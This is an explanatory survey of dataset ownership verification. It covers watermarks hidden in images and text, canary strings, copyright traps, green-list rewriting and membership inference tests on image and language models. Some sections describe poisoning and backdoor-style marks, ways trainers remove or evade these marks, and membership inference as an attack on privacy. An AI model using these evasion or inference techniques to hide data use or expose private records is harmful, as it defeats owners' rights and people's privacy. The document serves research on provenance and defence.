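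*HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025) also uses difficult pictures. The owner splits the dataset in half, trains a surrogate on each half, and uses it to measure the loss on the other half. The owner then takes the hardest pictures, those with the highest loss, and changes them by at most 4 color levels to widen the gap between the loss of a surrogate trained without them and that of one trained with them. The labels stay the same. Later, the owner compares the suspicious model's loss on each of these pictures with that of a surrogate that never trained on them. If the suspicious model's loss is lower by more than a threshold, the picture counts as used.

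Zhu and colleagues compared this with three backdoor marks and three kinds of membership inference on ISIC, a set of 10,015 photos of skin lesions. Each method used 100 test pictures. The table gives the AUC for four kinds of suspicious network, and the average test accuracy of the networks trained on the owner's data. All surrogates were WRN-28-2 networks.

| Method | WRN-28-2 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-11 | Test pictures correct |
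|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, one fixed wrong label | 0.845 | 0.900 | 0.734 | 0.999 | 2% |
| Visible patch, scattered wrong labels | 0.758 | 0.481 | 0.408 | 0.918 | 5% |
| Faint overlay, one fixed wrong label | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.694 | 0.763 | 2% |
| Membership inference (best average) | 0.658 | 0.722 | 0.778 | 0.772 | – |
| HoneyImage | 0.887 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.964 | 98% |

HoneyImage was the most consistent. Scattered labels, which were meant to make backdoors safer, made the mark useless on two of the four networks. On other datasets, the visible patch with a fixed label did slightly better than HoneyImage, with an AUC of 0.999 on satellite pictures compared with HoneyImage's 0.965.

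HoneyImage has no random key, so it can't give a p-value that holds for every innocent model. With the WRN-28-2, it wrongly counted 13% of the pictures as used when the network had not trained on them. An owner who looked at the total could still easily tell about 13 positives out of 100 from the 81 produced by the network that had trained on the pictures. But the total could be much higher for an innocent model that is better than the owner's surrogate and gets hard pictures right without having trained on them. Zhu and colleagues tested four fairly small networks and no vision transformers, the newer design behind many strong image models. Domain Watermark has the same difficulty, since it relies on innocent models getting pictures wrong.

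Bouaziz and colleagues avoid this problem by making the key random again. Their keys are pictures of pure noise, each with a label drawn at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The owner slightly alters some ordinary pictures so that training on them changes a surrogate model's weights in the same direction as training on the keys would, and publishes these pictures instead of the keys. For a key labeled "teapot", these are pictures of teapots, so their labels are correct. The altered pictures make up 0.1% of ImageNet, and Bouaziz and colleagues report no loss of accuracy.

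To test a model, the owner submits the noise pictures and counts how often the right label is among the model's top ten answers. Because the owner drew the labels at random, a model that wasn't trained on the owner's data has a 10 in 1,000 chance of matching each key, even if it gives the same ten answers for every noise picture. Three matches out of ten keys give a p-value of about 0.0001. The test offers the same kind of guarantee as radioactive data, but doesn't require the model's weights or probabilities. Detection was less confident when the trainer's network or training method differed from the owner's.

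### Models trained without labels

These marks all rely on labels, but many image models first train without any. In contrastive learning, for example, the trainer makes two altered versions of each picture and trains the network to give them similar features. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether six existing backdoor attacks on such models could serve as ownership marks. They dropped two because they require knowing what the model will later be used for, which an owner cannot know.

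The other four backdoor attacks don't have to work well as attacks to be useful as marks. The owner puts the trigger on pictures of many different things and measures how similar the model's outputs become. Even a weak backdoor makes them more similar. On CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded at most 39% of the time but still produced a detectable mark on all four kinds of contrastive model.

On ImageNet100, a set of larger photos, two of the four marks failed entirely. Of the two that worked, the stronger one was plainly visible because it pastes two pictures together. The other was less conspicuous but still noticeable on large photos. Both worked when the model returned features or probabilities, but not reliably when it returned only a label. In a test on CIFAR-10, both still worked after a trainer adapted the model to a new task. Most marks lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points,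 but one lowered a model's accuracy on a later task from 48.6% to 40.5%.

Dai and colleagues chose their detection thresholds by comparing four marked and 12 unmarked models in each setting. Zero false positives among 12 models is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because a test that wrongly flagged 20% of unmarked models would still produce that result about 7% of the time.

Owners can also test a pretrained model without marking their images. *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The owner gets the suspect model's features for some of the published pictures and trains a small decoder to reconstruct the features of hidden parts. If the model trained on the published set, the decoder should do better on the remaining published pictures than on private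 ones. Xie and colleagues tested models from ten training methods on ImageNet and got p-values far below 0.05, using only 3% of the training pictures.

The test draws 30 samples of 1,024 pictures from both the published set and the private set and compares the averages. With enough samples, even a small difference in difficulty between the two sets would produce a statistically significant result, even if the model had trained on neither. An owner can guard against this by choosing at random which pictures to keep private before publishing the rest.

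For image generators, the owner can look for the mark in the generated pictures. *SpectralCanary* (2026) adds faint, broad patterns to the training pictures and tests for them in the output of fine-tuned generators. One of its tests compares 30 pictures from the suspicious model with 300 from a generator fine-tuned on clean data. Here too, the p-value is only as reliable as the comparison, because two generators that were not trained on the marked pictures can still differ for other reasons.

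### Removing a mark

Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the trainer does nothing about the mark. They admit that analyzing the features would probably reveal the marking direction, and they describe their method as a proof of concept. The mark shifts the features of all marked images in a class in the same direction, so a trainer who suspects radioactive data can look for that shared shift even without the key.

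A trainer can also remove the mark without finding it. In *Mendata*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023) clean a dataset by starting with a small reference set that is mostly unmarked and altering the other pictures until their features are distributed like those of the reference set. They tested this on CIFAR-100, which they chose because radioactive data works less well on datasets with few classes, and marked 10% of the pictures. The owner detected the mark at p < 0.05 in all 20 models trained without cleaning, and in 2 to 10 of 20 trained after it, depending on how the trainer chose the reference set. At that threshold, an average of one in 20 models trained without any marked pictures would also test positive. Cleaning lowered accuracy from about 71% to between 65% and 69%, a larger drop than the mark caused.

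Other removal methods target backdoor marks or work on the model itself. *Towards Dataset Copyright Evasion Attack against Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) removed the marks of four ownership methods from image generators while preserving picture quality. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trains one model on the owner's data, then transfers what it learned about the task, but not the owner's identifying signals, to a second model. Ordinary distillation did not remove radioactive marks in the 2020 experiments, so a trainer has to remove them deliberately.

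Huang, Gong and Reiter's method still removed the mark when they reduced the allowed change from 10 color levels to 2. An owner might try a fainter mark because it would make the marked pictures more like the reference set and give the trainer less to correct. In their test, however, the fainter mark was harder for the owner to detect even before removal.

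## Marking text so that its use can be proved

An owner can hide a mark in a photo by changing each color value slightly, but readers notice when a word changes. Text owners can put the mark where readers don't look, such as in the hidden code of a web page, or work it into their choice of words. Both kinds of mark depend on how language models learn. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a passage is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. As with image models, training lowers the loss, especially on passages that occur often.

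### A random string and the rank test

The simplest mark is a canary, a random string that the owner puts in published text only to test for it later. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number, such as 456-844-200, to each article. When the publisher suspects that a model trained on an article, it computes the model's loss on that article's number and on every other nine-digit number, then ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If the article's number comes near the top of this list of a billion, that would be very unlikely had the model never trained on the article.

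A short proof shows how remarkable. Let X be the set of possible strings and |X| their number. If the trainer did not use the string, the model would have been the same whichever string the publisher had drawn. The sorted list is therefore fixed before anyone looks at the draw, and at most k strings can be in its top k places. Since the publisher drew each string with equal probability, the chance of having drawn one of those k is

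P(rank ≤ k) ≤ k / |X|.

This holds for every model the trainer could have produced, so it also holds on average over all of them. For a nine-digit number whose loss is among the 1,000 lowest, the p-value is at most one in a million. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the training data or train a model for comparison. It can also compare the real number's loss with those of 9,999 others drawn at random instead of computing all billion. If the real number has the lowest loss, the p-value is 1 in 10,000.

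The proof requires the publisher to draw the string at random before release, and the string must not affect anything else in the training data. Suppose a novelist picked the hero's name at random from a list. Reviews and fan pages would repeat the name, so a model trained only on those pages would also have a low loss on the name. A meaningless string in a page's hidden code avoids this problem because hardly anyone except a crawler will read it.

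The bound limits false alarms but doesn't make the test sensitive. A number that appears in only one article will probably leave no trace in a large model, so the test will find nothing even if the trainer used the article. The publisher can get a stronger signal by putting the same number in many articles.

### How many copies, and how long

Wei, Wang and Jia measured how strong such a signal gets in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024). They added one random string to the end of a set of documents, trained a model on them, and compared its loss on that string with its losses on other random strings. They express the result as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the added string's loss and the average of the others. A score of −2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. They consider −4 strong enough for most owners who run several tests.

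In small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more documents lowered the loss on the string, but marking more than about 200 made little further difference because a loss cannot fall below zero. Longer strings helped because the loss is an average over the string's tokens. An average over more tokens varies less from one unused string to the next, so the same drop in loss stands out more clearly.

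A larger training set weakened the mark, but a larger model offset this effect. With an 80-character string in 256 documents, the loss on the string rose as the training set grew in a model with 70 million weights, but hardly changed in one with 410 million.

Wei and colleagues could not train a really large model, so they tested BLOOM-176B, an existing model with 176 billion weights, on random-looking strings from its training data. The strings were hashes, which a program computes from a file and which programmers often post. BLOOM-176B trained on 341 billion tokens of mostly public text, so they could count how often each hash appeared. They estimate that a hash has to occur at least 90 times for reliable detection. A 128-character hash could score beyond −10 with only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 to be strong. Two long hashes with many occurrences scored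 badly because the repeats were all in the same document, so an owner should spread the copies over many pages.

The figure of 90 is encouraging for a small website, but it is based on a threshold score of −2. An owner who plans to accuse somebody needs a longer string or more copies.

The second mark that Wei and colleagues tested replaces letters in the text with lookalikes from other alphabets, which appear identical on a screen. The owner tosses a coin for each of 28 upper- and lower-case letters and, on heads, replaces that letter in all the documents. Tossing new coins for every word gives a stronger mark. A reader still sees "have", but the model's software may split the word into four rare tokens instead of one common one, and the model learns the unusual sequence. In 256 documents, the word-by-word version was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters.

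Lookalike characters work less well if many owners use them. Most words can be written with lookalikes in only a few ways, so a model trained on several owners' marked texts will have learned most of these versions, and no single owner's version stands out. Random strings did not interfere with each other like this. Lookalikes also cause trouble for search engines and other programs that read the page, and a trainer can convert them back to normal letters.

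### Copyright traps and deduplication

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch copiers. Similarly, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, put machine-written sentences into 7,500 public-domain books. The books were then used to train CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens. A 50-token trap repeated 100 times in a book was barely detectable, with an AUC of 0.52. Repeating a 100-token trap 1,000 times raised the AUC to 0.75.

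An AUC of 0.75 is still weak evidence for a single author, because in a rank test it corresponds to an average p-value of about 0.25. A publisher with hundreds of marked books could combine the results, but the marking adds a lot of text, since 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap come to 100,000 tokens, about as much as the average book in the study. CroissantLLM is probably a harder case than BLOOM because it has less than a hundredth of the weights and was trained on more than eight times as much text. Traps made of unusual wording were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.65 for the most ordinary ones.

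A novelist is unlikely to print the same sentence 1,000 times, but a website can include the repetitions where readers won't see them. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that the crawler software used by Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, picked it up.

Repetition makes a mark vulnerable to deduplication, the removal of repeated text from a training set. Many trainers remove only whole documents that are nearly identical, which leaves traps in place. Some also remove any passage of 50 or more tokens that appears more than once. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) avoided this by making every copy slightly different. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each containing ten copies of a 100-token trap. Identical copies gave an AUC of 0.90, copies with four tokens replaced gave 0.87, and a single copy gave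 0.59. If the owner spaces the four replacements evenly, no two copies share a run of 50 tokens. The AUCs are higher than in the earlier study because the fine-tuning data contained little besides the marked books, so they don't show how well ten copies would work in a full training run.

Data cleaning is more likely to remove random characters than invented sentences. Meeus and colleagues found that common filters for odd or badly formed text did not remove their traps. In *SLIM*, Wu and Cao (2026) found that a compression program easily picked out random characters because they compress much less than normal writing. An owner who uses sentences can still run a valid rank test by generating many of them in the same way and drawing one at random.

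### Green lists

In a second family of marks, the owner has a language model rewrite each document with a slight, secret preference for certain words, so the documents don't need to share a repeated string. The method comes from a 2023 watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues for recognizing machine-written text.

At each step, the program combines the last few tokens, usually two, with the owner's key to pick a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then adds δ to the score of every green token before the model chooses the next one. This multiplies a green token's odds against any token not on the list by e^δ, or about 55 when δ is 4. Because the list changes with the preceding tokens, the text doesn't favor particular words in a way a reader could spot. For example, 73% of the tokens are green in the rewritten physics question "What factor, aside from an object's mass,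 determines its acceleration?", compared with about 50% in unmarked text.

A model trained on marked text becomes slightly more likely to predict green tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detect this by running marked text through the suspect model and checking whether its most probable token at each position is on the green list. If the model wasn't trained on marked text, about half of its predictions should be green. So if K of N predictions are green, the p-value is the chance of getting at least K heads in N tosses of a fair coin.

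A small preference for green tokens is enough evidence when many predictions are tested. In one test of a model that had trained on a marked set of exam questions, 53% of 47,000 predictions were green. The standard deviation of that percentage is 0.23 points, so 53% is 13 standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance, and the p-value is about 10⁻³⁹.

The calculation assumes that the predictions are independent, which is easy to get wrong. The same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so the tester should count each combination only once. The marked text in the prompt is also mostly green, so a model that copies phrases from its prompt will produce green tokens even if it never trained on marked text. When Sander and colleagues didn't correct for this, a model that hadn't trained on marked text, tested through its written answers, got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰,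 which would look like overwhelming evidence against an innocent trainer. With the correction, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

Natural language can also cause a bias, because some phrases are much more common than others and a key might happen to make many of them green. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) recommends trying many keys on unmarked text and choosing one whose p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The owner has to do this before release.

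In 2024, Sander and colleagues studied the case of AI companies whose rivals train on their chatbots' answers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 100,000 questions and answers, some of them marked. When they had the model's weights and knew the marked text, marking 1% of the data gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. When they did not know which texts the trainer had used, they needed to mark 5% to get below 10⁻⁵. Fine-tuning the model again on human-written text weakened the signal but did not remove it. With 10% of the data marked, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *TextSeal*, a watermark from 2026, is also meant to reveal this kind of copying.

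An author's text is more likely to end up in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model trains on huge amounts of mostly unselected text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, using benchmarks, the standard exams that developers use to compare models. People who write benchmarks also want to know who used their data, because a model that trained on the questions gets a better score than it deserves. The researchers rewrote three benchmarks with green lists and trained models with a billion weights on 10 billion tokens, adding the benchmarks a controlled number of times. The table shows the p-value and, in brackets, how many percentage points the model gained on the exam.

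| Times added | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000) | MMLU sample (325,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 (0) | 0.5 (0) | 0.13 (0) |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 0.000002 (+5.1) |
| 8 | 0.000003 (+9.5) | 0.00003 (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test gives strong evidence when the model has gained a lot from the benchmark, so it suits benchmark owners. A novelist may object to the copying whether or not the model learned much from the book, and the test would not help if the book appeared once in a much larger training set.

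The test also loses power if the suspect model and the rewriting model split text into different tokens, because the tester can score only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. A trainer can also rewrite the text again to avoid detection.

### STAMP: one public version and several private ones

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, use green lists to create a comparison instead of counting green tokens. The owner has a language model rewrite each document several times, each time with a different key. The owner then draws one version at random to publish and keeps the others private. To test a model, the owner computes its perplexity on each version, which is e raised to the power of the loss. For each document, the owner takes the difference

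d = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

and then checks whether these differences are negative on average, using the paired t-test

t = (mean of d) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of documents. For an innocent model, any of the versions could have been the public one, so the differences should average about zero. A model that trained on the public versions should have a lower perplexity on them.

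Rastogi and colleagues continued training Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion weights, on 6.7 billion tokens that included four marked benchmarks. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the text. Tests of whether the model had trained on the benchmarks gave p-values from 0.000007 to 0.0007. Rewriting the questions without green lists gave weaker results, from 0.001 to 0.02. Ordinary membership inference on single questions did no better than guessing. Twelve control tests used either a model that had not trained on the marked data or questions that the owner had held back, and their p-values were between 0.07 and 0.73.

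About 600 exam questions were enough for a p-value of around 0.001, and keeping more than five private versions hardly helped. The method also worked on longer texts, with p-values of 3 × 10⁻¹² for 500 research paper abstracts and 0.002 for 44 newsletter posts. The signal weakened as the training set grew, although most of the decline came before 4 billion tokens. A commercial model may train on thousands of times more text than that. Larger models memorize more, but the study did not test whether this offsets the effect of the extra text.

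One weakness is that a model could have a lower perplexity on the public version without having trained on the owner's page, because it trained on a blog that quotes that version. Rastogi and colleagues argue that publication affects all versions equally because they have the same meaning, but a quotation copies the wording of only the public version. The effect is probably small for a short quotation, but a widely quoted article could give a misleading result.

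### Whether an author will accept the rewriting

The owner cannot publish the original and keep the rewritten versions for comparison. Language models tend to give a higher probability to machine-written text than to human writing, so the comparison would be biased even for a model that never trained on the text. Rastogi and colleagues found that a simple program using only word counts could often tell the originals from the rewrites, but could not tell apart rewrites made with different keys. With STAMP, the owner therefore publishes a machine-rewritten version of the text.

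Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to judge rewritten versions of their own abstracts. Of 40 abstracts, the researchers preferred the rewritten version of 4, found 24 rewrites acceptable as they were, and wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to 1. They would therefore have published 70% of the rewrites without changes. That is a good result for abstracts, but these are short, factual and written in a fairly standard style, so a poet or a columnist would probably be less willing to accept a rewrite.

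If the author corrects only the public version, it will differ from the private ones in more than its key, and comparing them will no longer be fair. The author should therefore correct every version before randomly choosing which one to publish.

Some texts leave little room for different wording. In the 2025 benchmark study, Sander and colleagues found that a small model garbled some technical questions when it rewrote them. A larger model did better, but its output stayed so close to the natural wording that the researchers had to raise δ to 8 to get as many green tokens as the small model produced at δ = 2. Mathematics and computer code are even harder to watermark, because changing a symbol changes the meaning.

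Replacing letters with lookalikes keeps the author's prose but can make the text less useful to machines. Mistral 7B, an open model, correctly answered 67% of the questions in the original version of one benchmark, 66% after STAMP rewrote it, and 46% with lookalike letters.

### What the tester needs from the model

The rank test and STAMP both require the model's probability for every token in a text the owner supplies. The green-list test on marked text requires the model's most probable next token at each position. White-box access provides all of this, but many public interfaces no longer return token probabilities. Wu and Cao consider tests based on loss or perplexity impractical for commercial services.

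Green-list watermarks can also be detected from a model's written answers alone. In the 2024 study, Sander and colleagues prompted the fine-tuned model with its own training questions and counted green tokens in its replies. When 1% of the fine-tuning data was marked, they got a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ from about 10,000 queries. Few authors' work will make up 1% of a model's training data. The trainer could run the more powerful test for the owner without releasing the weights, but would have to agree to do so and would need the watermark key.

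### An owner with only one document

Someone with a single essay does not have 90 pages or 600 exam questions to mark. Wu and Cao designed SLIM for owners with this little text, and for those who can only send the model prompts and read its answers.

The owner splits a passage about a fifth of the way through. A language model then paraphrases the opening K times and writes a different continuation for each paraphrase. The owner publishes all K versions. A model that trains on them learns that nearly the same opening can lead to many different texts, so its answers vary unusually widely when someone prompts it with that opening.

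To test for this, the owner sends the opening to the model 60 times and compares the first three words of the answers. Then the owner does the same with the last three words of the opening removed, to see how much the answers normally vary. A t-test compares the two sets of similarities. The owner also needs a baseline, which can come from running the same test on the model before fine-tuning or on a collection of unmarked passages.

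Wu and Cao fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on 500,000 abstracts. With 16 versions of a passage, the test clearly separated marked passages from unmarked ones. Without the original model for comparison, they used 64 versions, and all three marked passages fell far outside the range of 60 unmarked ones. The mark survived further fine-tuning, though only narrowly in the worst case. It did not work on a model with a billion weights.

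These results are promising but come from only three marked passages. The t-test cannot give a valid p-value by itself, because it treats the 1,770 pairs among 60 answers as independent. A comparison with 60 unmarked passages can't give a p-value below 1 in 61. An owner could get a stronger guarantee by preparing many passages in the same way and publishing one at random, which would make the test a rank test again.

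"Low coverage" also has a fairly narrow meaning here. Sixteen abstracts out of 500,000 are 0.003% of the training set, a larger share than any of STAMP's benchmarks had. SLIM reduces the number of different texts an owner has to mark, but the signal still weakened as the training set grew, and Wu and Cao expect owners to need more versions for larger training sets. Automated filters did not catch the marked passages, but Wu and Cao admit that a person who looks closely may notice something odd. A regular reader of a blog would probably notice 16 versions of the same opening, each with a different continuation.

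## Testing for use when the data carries no mark

An owner has to add a mark before the trainer copies the data. LAION had downloaded Robert Kneschke's photo two years before he found out. An owner in that position can only test a finished model for traces of the unmarked work.

### A privacy attack

Membership inference began as an attack on privacy. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) considered an attacker who has a copy of somebody's medical record and can query a model. If a hospital trained the model on records of patients with one disease, an attacker who can tell that this record was among them learns the person's diagnosis.

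A model is usually more confident about records it trained on, because training lowers the loss on them. The size of this difference varies between models, so the attacker needs something to compare it with. Shokri and colleagues trained several "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the model under attack. They knew which records each shadow model had trained on, so they could train a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on those records from their outputs on others. They then applied the classifier to the outputs of the model under attack.

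"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" (Shokri et al., 2017) reports a test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. The test was run on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 shopping records, without knowing what kind of model either service used. Median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on hospital records from Texas was over 70%. These training sets were very small by current standards, which makes the test much easier.

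### A separate standard for each item

The simplest test needs no shadow models and counts an item as used if its loss is below a fixed threshold. When Carlini and colleagues tried it, it identified no used pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%, because some pictures have a low loss even on models that never trained on them. A high loss is more useful because it suggests the trainer did not use the picture. None of the 1% of pictures with the highest loss had been in the training set.

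Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, sets a separate standard for each picture. The owner trains many reference models, which are shadow models under another name, on random halves of a large collection. About half of the models therefore train on any given picture. Each model gives the picture's correct label a probability p, which the owner converts to

φ = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

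Unlike the loss, these values roughly follow a bell curve. The owner fits one curve to the values from the models that trained on the picture and another to the values from the models that did not. The score for the suspect model is

Λ = height of the "trained" curve at φ / height of the "not trained" curve at φ,

where φ is the suspect model's own value.

Suppose the suspect model gives the correct labels of two pictures a probability of 0.99. Both then have a loss of 0.01, so a single loss threshold would treat them the same. Both also have a φ of about 4.6. The other numbers here are made up, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1. For an ordinary photo of a horse, the average φ is 4.5 for reference models that trained on it and 4.0 for the others. At 4.6 the two curves are almost equally high, and Λ is about 1.2, which is hardly any evidence that the suspect model trained on the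 photo. For a photo of a horse in a swimming pool, the average is 4.0 for models that trained on it and 0 for the others, because a model that never trained on it gives the correct label a probability of only about 0.5. Λ is then over 30,000, which is strong evidence that the suspect model trained on the photo.

The 30,000 figure may be inaccurate because it depends on the height of a bell curve 4.6 standard deviations from its center, and a few hundred reference models are too few to check the curve that far out.

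With 256 reference models and a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 27.6% in CIFAR-100. For a small language model trained on the same sentences 20 times, it identified 1.4%. Training one CIFAR-10 model takes six minutes, so training 256 takes about a day.

An owner can also train only models that did not use the picture, and calculate how unusual the suspect model's φ would be among them. In the example, such a model has about a 27% chance of a φ of 4.6 or more for the ordinary horse, and a 2 in a million chance for the one in the pool. The owner can train these models before knowing which pictures to test. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version found at most a fifth fewer of the items used in training than the full version did.

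These tests don't require the model's weights, as long as the model returns probabilities. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes such black-box tests as nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the final loss is the best single indicator of whether a model trained on an item.

### Why language models are harder to test

Developers usually train a large language model on each document only about once, so each document has little effect on the model. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, applied five tests to Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. The creators of Pythia's training set, the Pile, had set aside text from the same sources, which allowed a fair comparison between used and unused text. Most of the tests barely beat guessing. For the largest model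 and Wikipedia articles, the AUC was 0.516 with the plain loss and 0.579 when a ready-made reference model corrected for difficulty. Only code from GitHub gave AUCs above 0.6.

This is partly because the training set is large and training makes only one pass through it. In a separate set of models, the tests did better the more times a model had gone through its data.

Unused texts also overlap with the training data. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unused Wikipedia text also occur in the training set. The average was 41.0% for medical papers and 76.9% for GitHub. A model can have a low loss on an article it never trained on because it trained on the same quotations and stock phrases elsewhere. When the researchers kept only unused medical papers with an overlap of at most 20%, the AUC of the plain loss rose from 0.506 to 0.780. That test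 is not fair, though, because it selects the unused papers least like the training data.

Some earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7, but they counted Wikipedia articles from before the model's cutoff date as used and later ones as unused. Newer articles are harder to predict because they mention new people and events, so the AUCs partly measured the articles' age. When Duan and colleagues set up the comparison this way, the AUC with the reference model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

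Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed the confusion in *LLM Dataset Inference*. In a benchmark of this kind, they replaced the old articles the model had trained on with old articles it had not. A popular test, which looks only at the least likely tokens of each text, still separated the old articles from the new ones with an AUC of 0.7, even though the model had trained on neither group. An owner can easily make the same mistake by comparing articles published years ago with this year's drafts.

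*CheckMIABench* (2026) tests a copy of Pythia saved shortly before the end of the first pass through the data, and compares texts the model had already trained on with texts that came later in the training order. A classifier with no access to the model couldn't tell the two groups apart, so a test can't succeed just by detecting differences between the texts themselves. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, no membership inference test had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

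The tests also depend on exact wording. In texts the model had trained on, Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. A loss threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of unused Wikipedia texts flagged only 2.3% of these edited ones. An owner should therefore test the published version rather than the manuscript.

### How far the strongest tests go

Duan and colleagues could not tell whether a stronger test would work, because training reference models for a large language model takes so much compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, ran LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They trained over 4,000 reference models on web text and used 128 for each test. The models under test made one pass through their training data, with about 20 tokens per weight,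 a common ratio for efficient training.

LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed between 0.547 and 0.699, with no steady trend as the models got larger. It did better only under less typical training conditions. For example, its AUC on a model with 44 million weights was 0.620 after one pass over the training data, and 0.744 when the model instead trained twice on half of that data. Longer texts and texts used late in training tended to be easier to detect.

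A membership inference score is poor evidence about any single text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for a model with 140 million weights and found that 713 were in the training set. Guessing would have found about 500, since the model had trained on half of the candidates. An owner who made an accusation over each of the 1,000 texts would be wrong 287 times. In the final version of the paper, Hayes and colleagues add that many decisions about single texts are statistically no different from a coin flip, because they depend on random details of the training run.

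The model also can't necessarily reproduce a detected text. Even the easiest of the 713 texts to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave the test an even better reference model. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion weights whose developers publish the training data and its order. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. Then they reran the model's final 50-billion-token training stage, replacing some of the original text with the chosen documents. The official model could serve as the reference because it had trained on the same text in the same order, except for the inserted documents.

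For new documents inserted once, the test had an AUC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% it found only 3.8% of them. At that rate, if a trainer had used one in ten of the documents an owner tests, about 70% of the positives would be wrong. No real owner has a reference model as good as the one in this test. A rerun of the official training with the data in another order was almost as good a reference, but tests without any reference model had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57.

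Repetition makes detection much easier. The test found most of the papers that appeared between four and eight times. Documents seen early in training are harder to detect, because those from the first sixth of the training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of it. Turning the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect, so the test may still work when the trainer has released only the assistant.

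### Pooling the evidence from a collection

Many owners hold more than one document and can combine weak evidence from each. Suppose used texts score higher than unused ones by a tenth of a standard deviation, which gives an AUC of about 0.53. If the owner compares the averages of n used and n unused texts, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. With 100 texts of each kind, the expected difference is 0.7 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.24. With 1,000 of each, it is 2.2 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.013.

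Dataset inference uses this effect. Maini and two colleagues introduced it for classifiers in 2021 and proved, for a simplified model, that tests of single items approach guessing as the training set grows. In the 2024 version for language models, the owner needs published texts and unpublished ones of the same kind, such as drafts, and divides each set in two. The owner computes many scores for every text, including the loss and the change in loss after adding typos. No single score works for all kinds of writing, so the owner trains a simple linear model on the first halves to find the combination of scores that best separates published from unpublished texts. The owner then applies that combination to the second halves and compares the results with a t-test.

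Maini and colleagues tested this on Pythia and needed only 1,000 texts. The p-value was below 0.1 for every part of the Pile, and above 0.5 whenever they compared two sets of unused text. An accuser would want a stricter threshold than 0.1, which allows a false alarm in one of every ten tests on unused text. The test needs the model's loss values, and they suggest that a neutral arbiter could obtain these from the trainer.

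As in the test of pretrained image models, pooling magnifies any difference between the two sets, whatever its cause. If the drafts contain more mistakes and are a tenth of a standard deviation harder to predict, the test will also give a p-value of about 0.013 for a model trained on neither set. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns that even a benchmark's own training and test questions may differ enough to cause false positives.

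Banaei and colleagues measured the size of such differences. After their model trained on the inserted documents, research papers that they had never inserted also became easier to predict, by 0.042 per token on the log scale. Inserting a particular paper made it easier to predict by only a further 0.023. The shared improvement cancels out in their coin-toss pairs, and 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting use at a p-value of 0.05. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was the published model from before the final training stage. An owner can copy this design by writing articles in similar pairs and tossing a coin to decide which one of each pair to publish.

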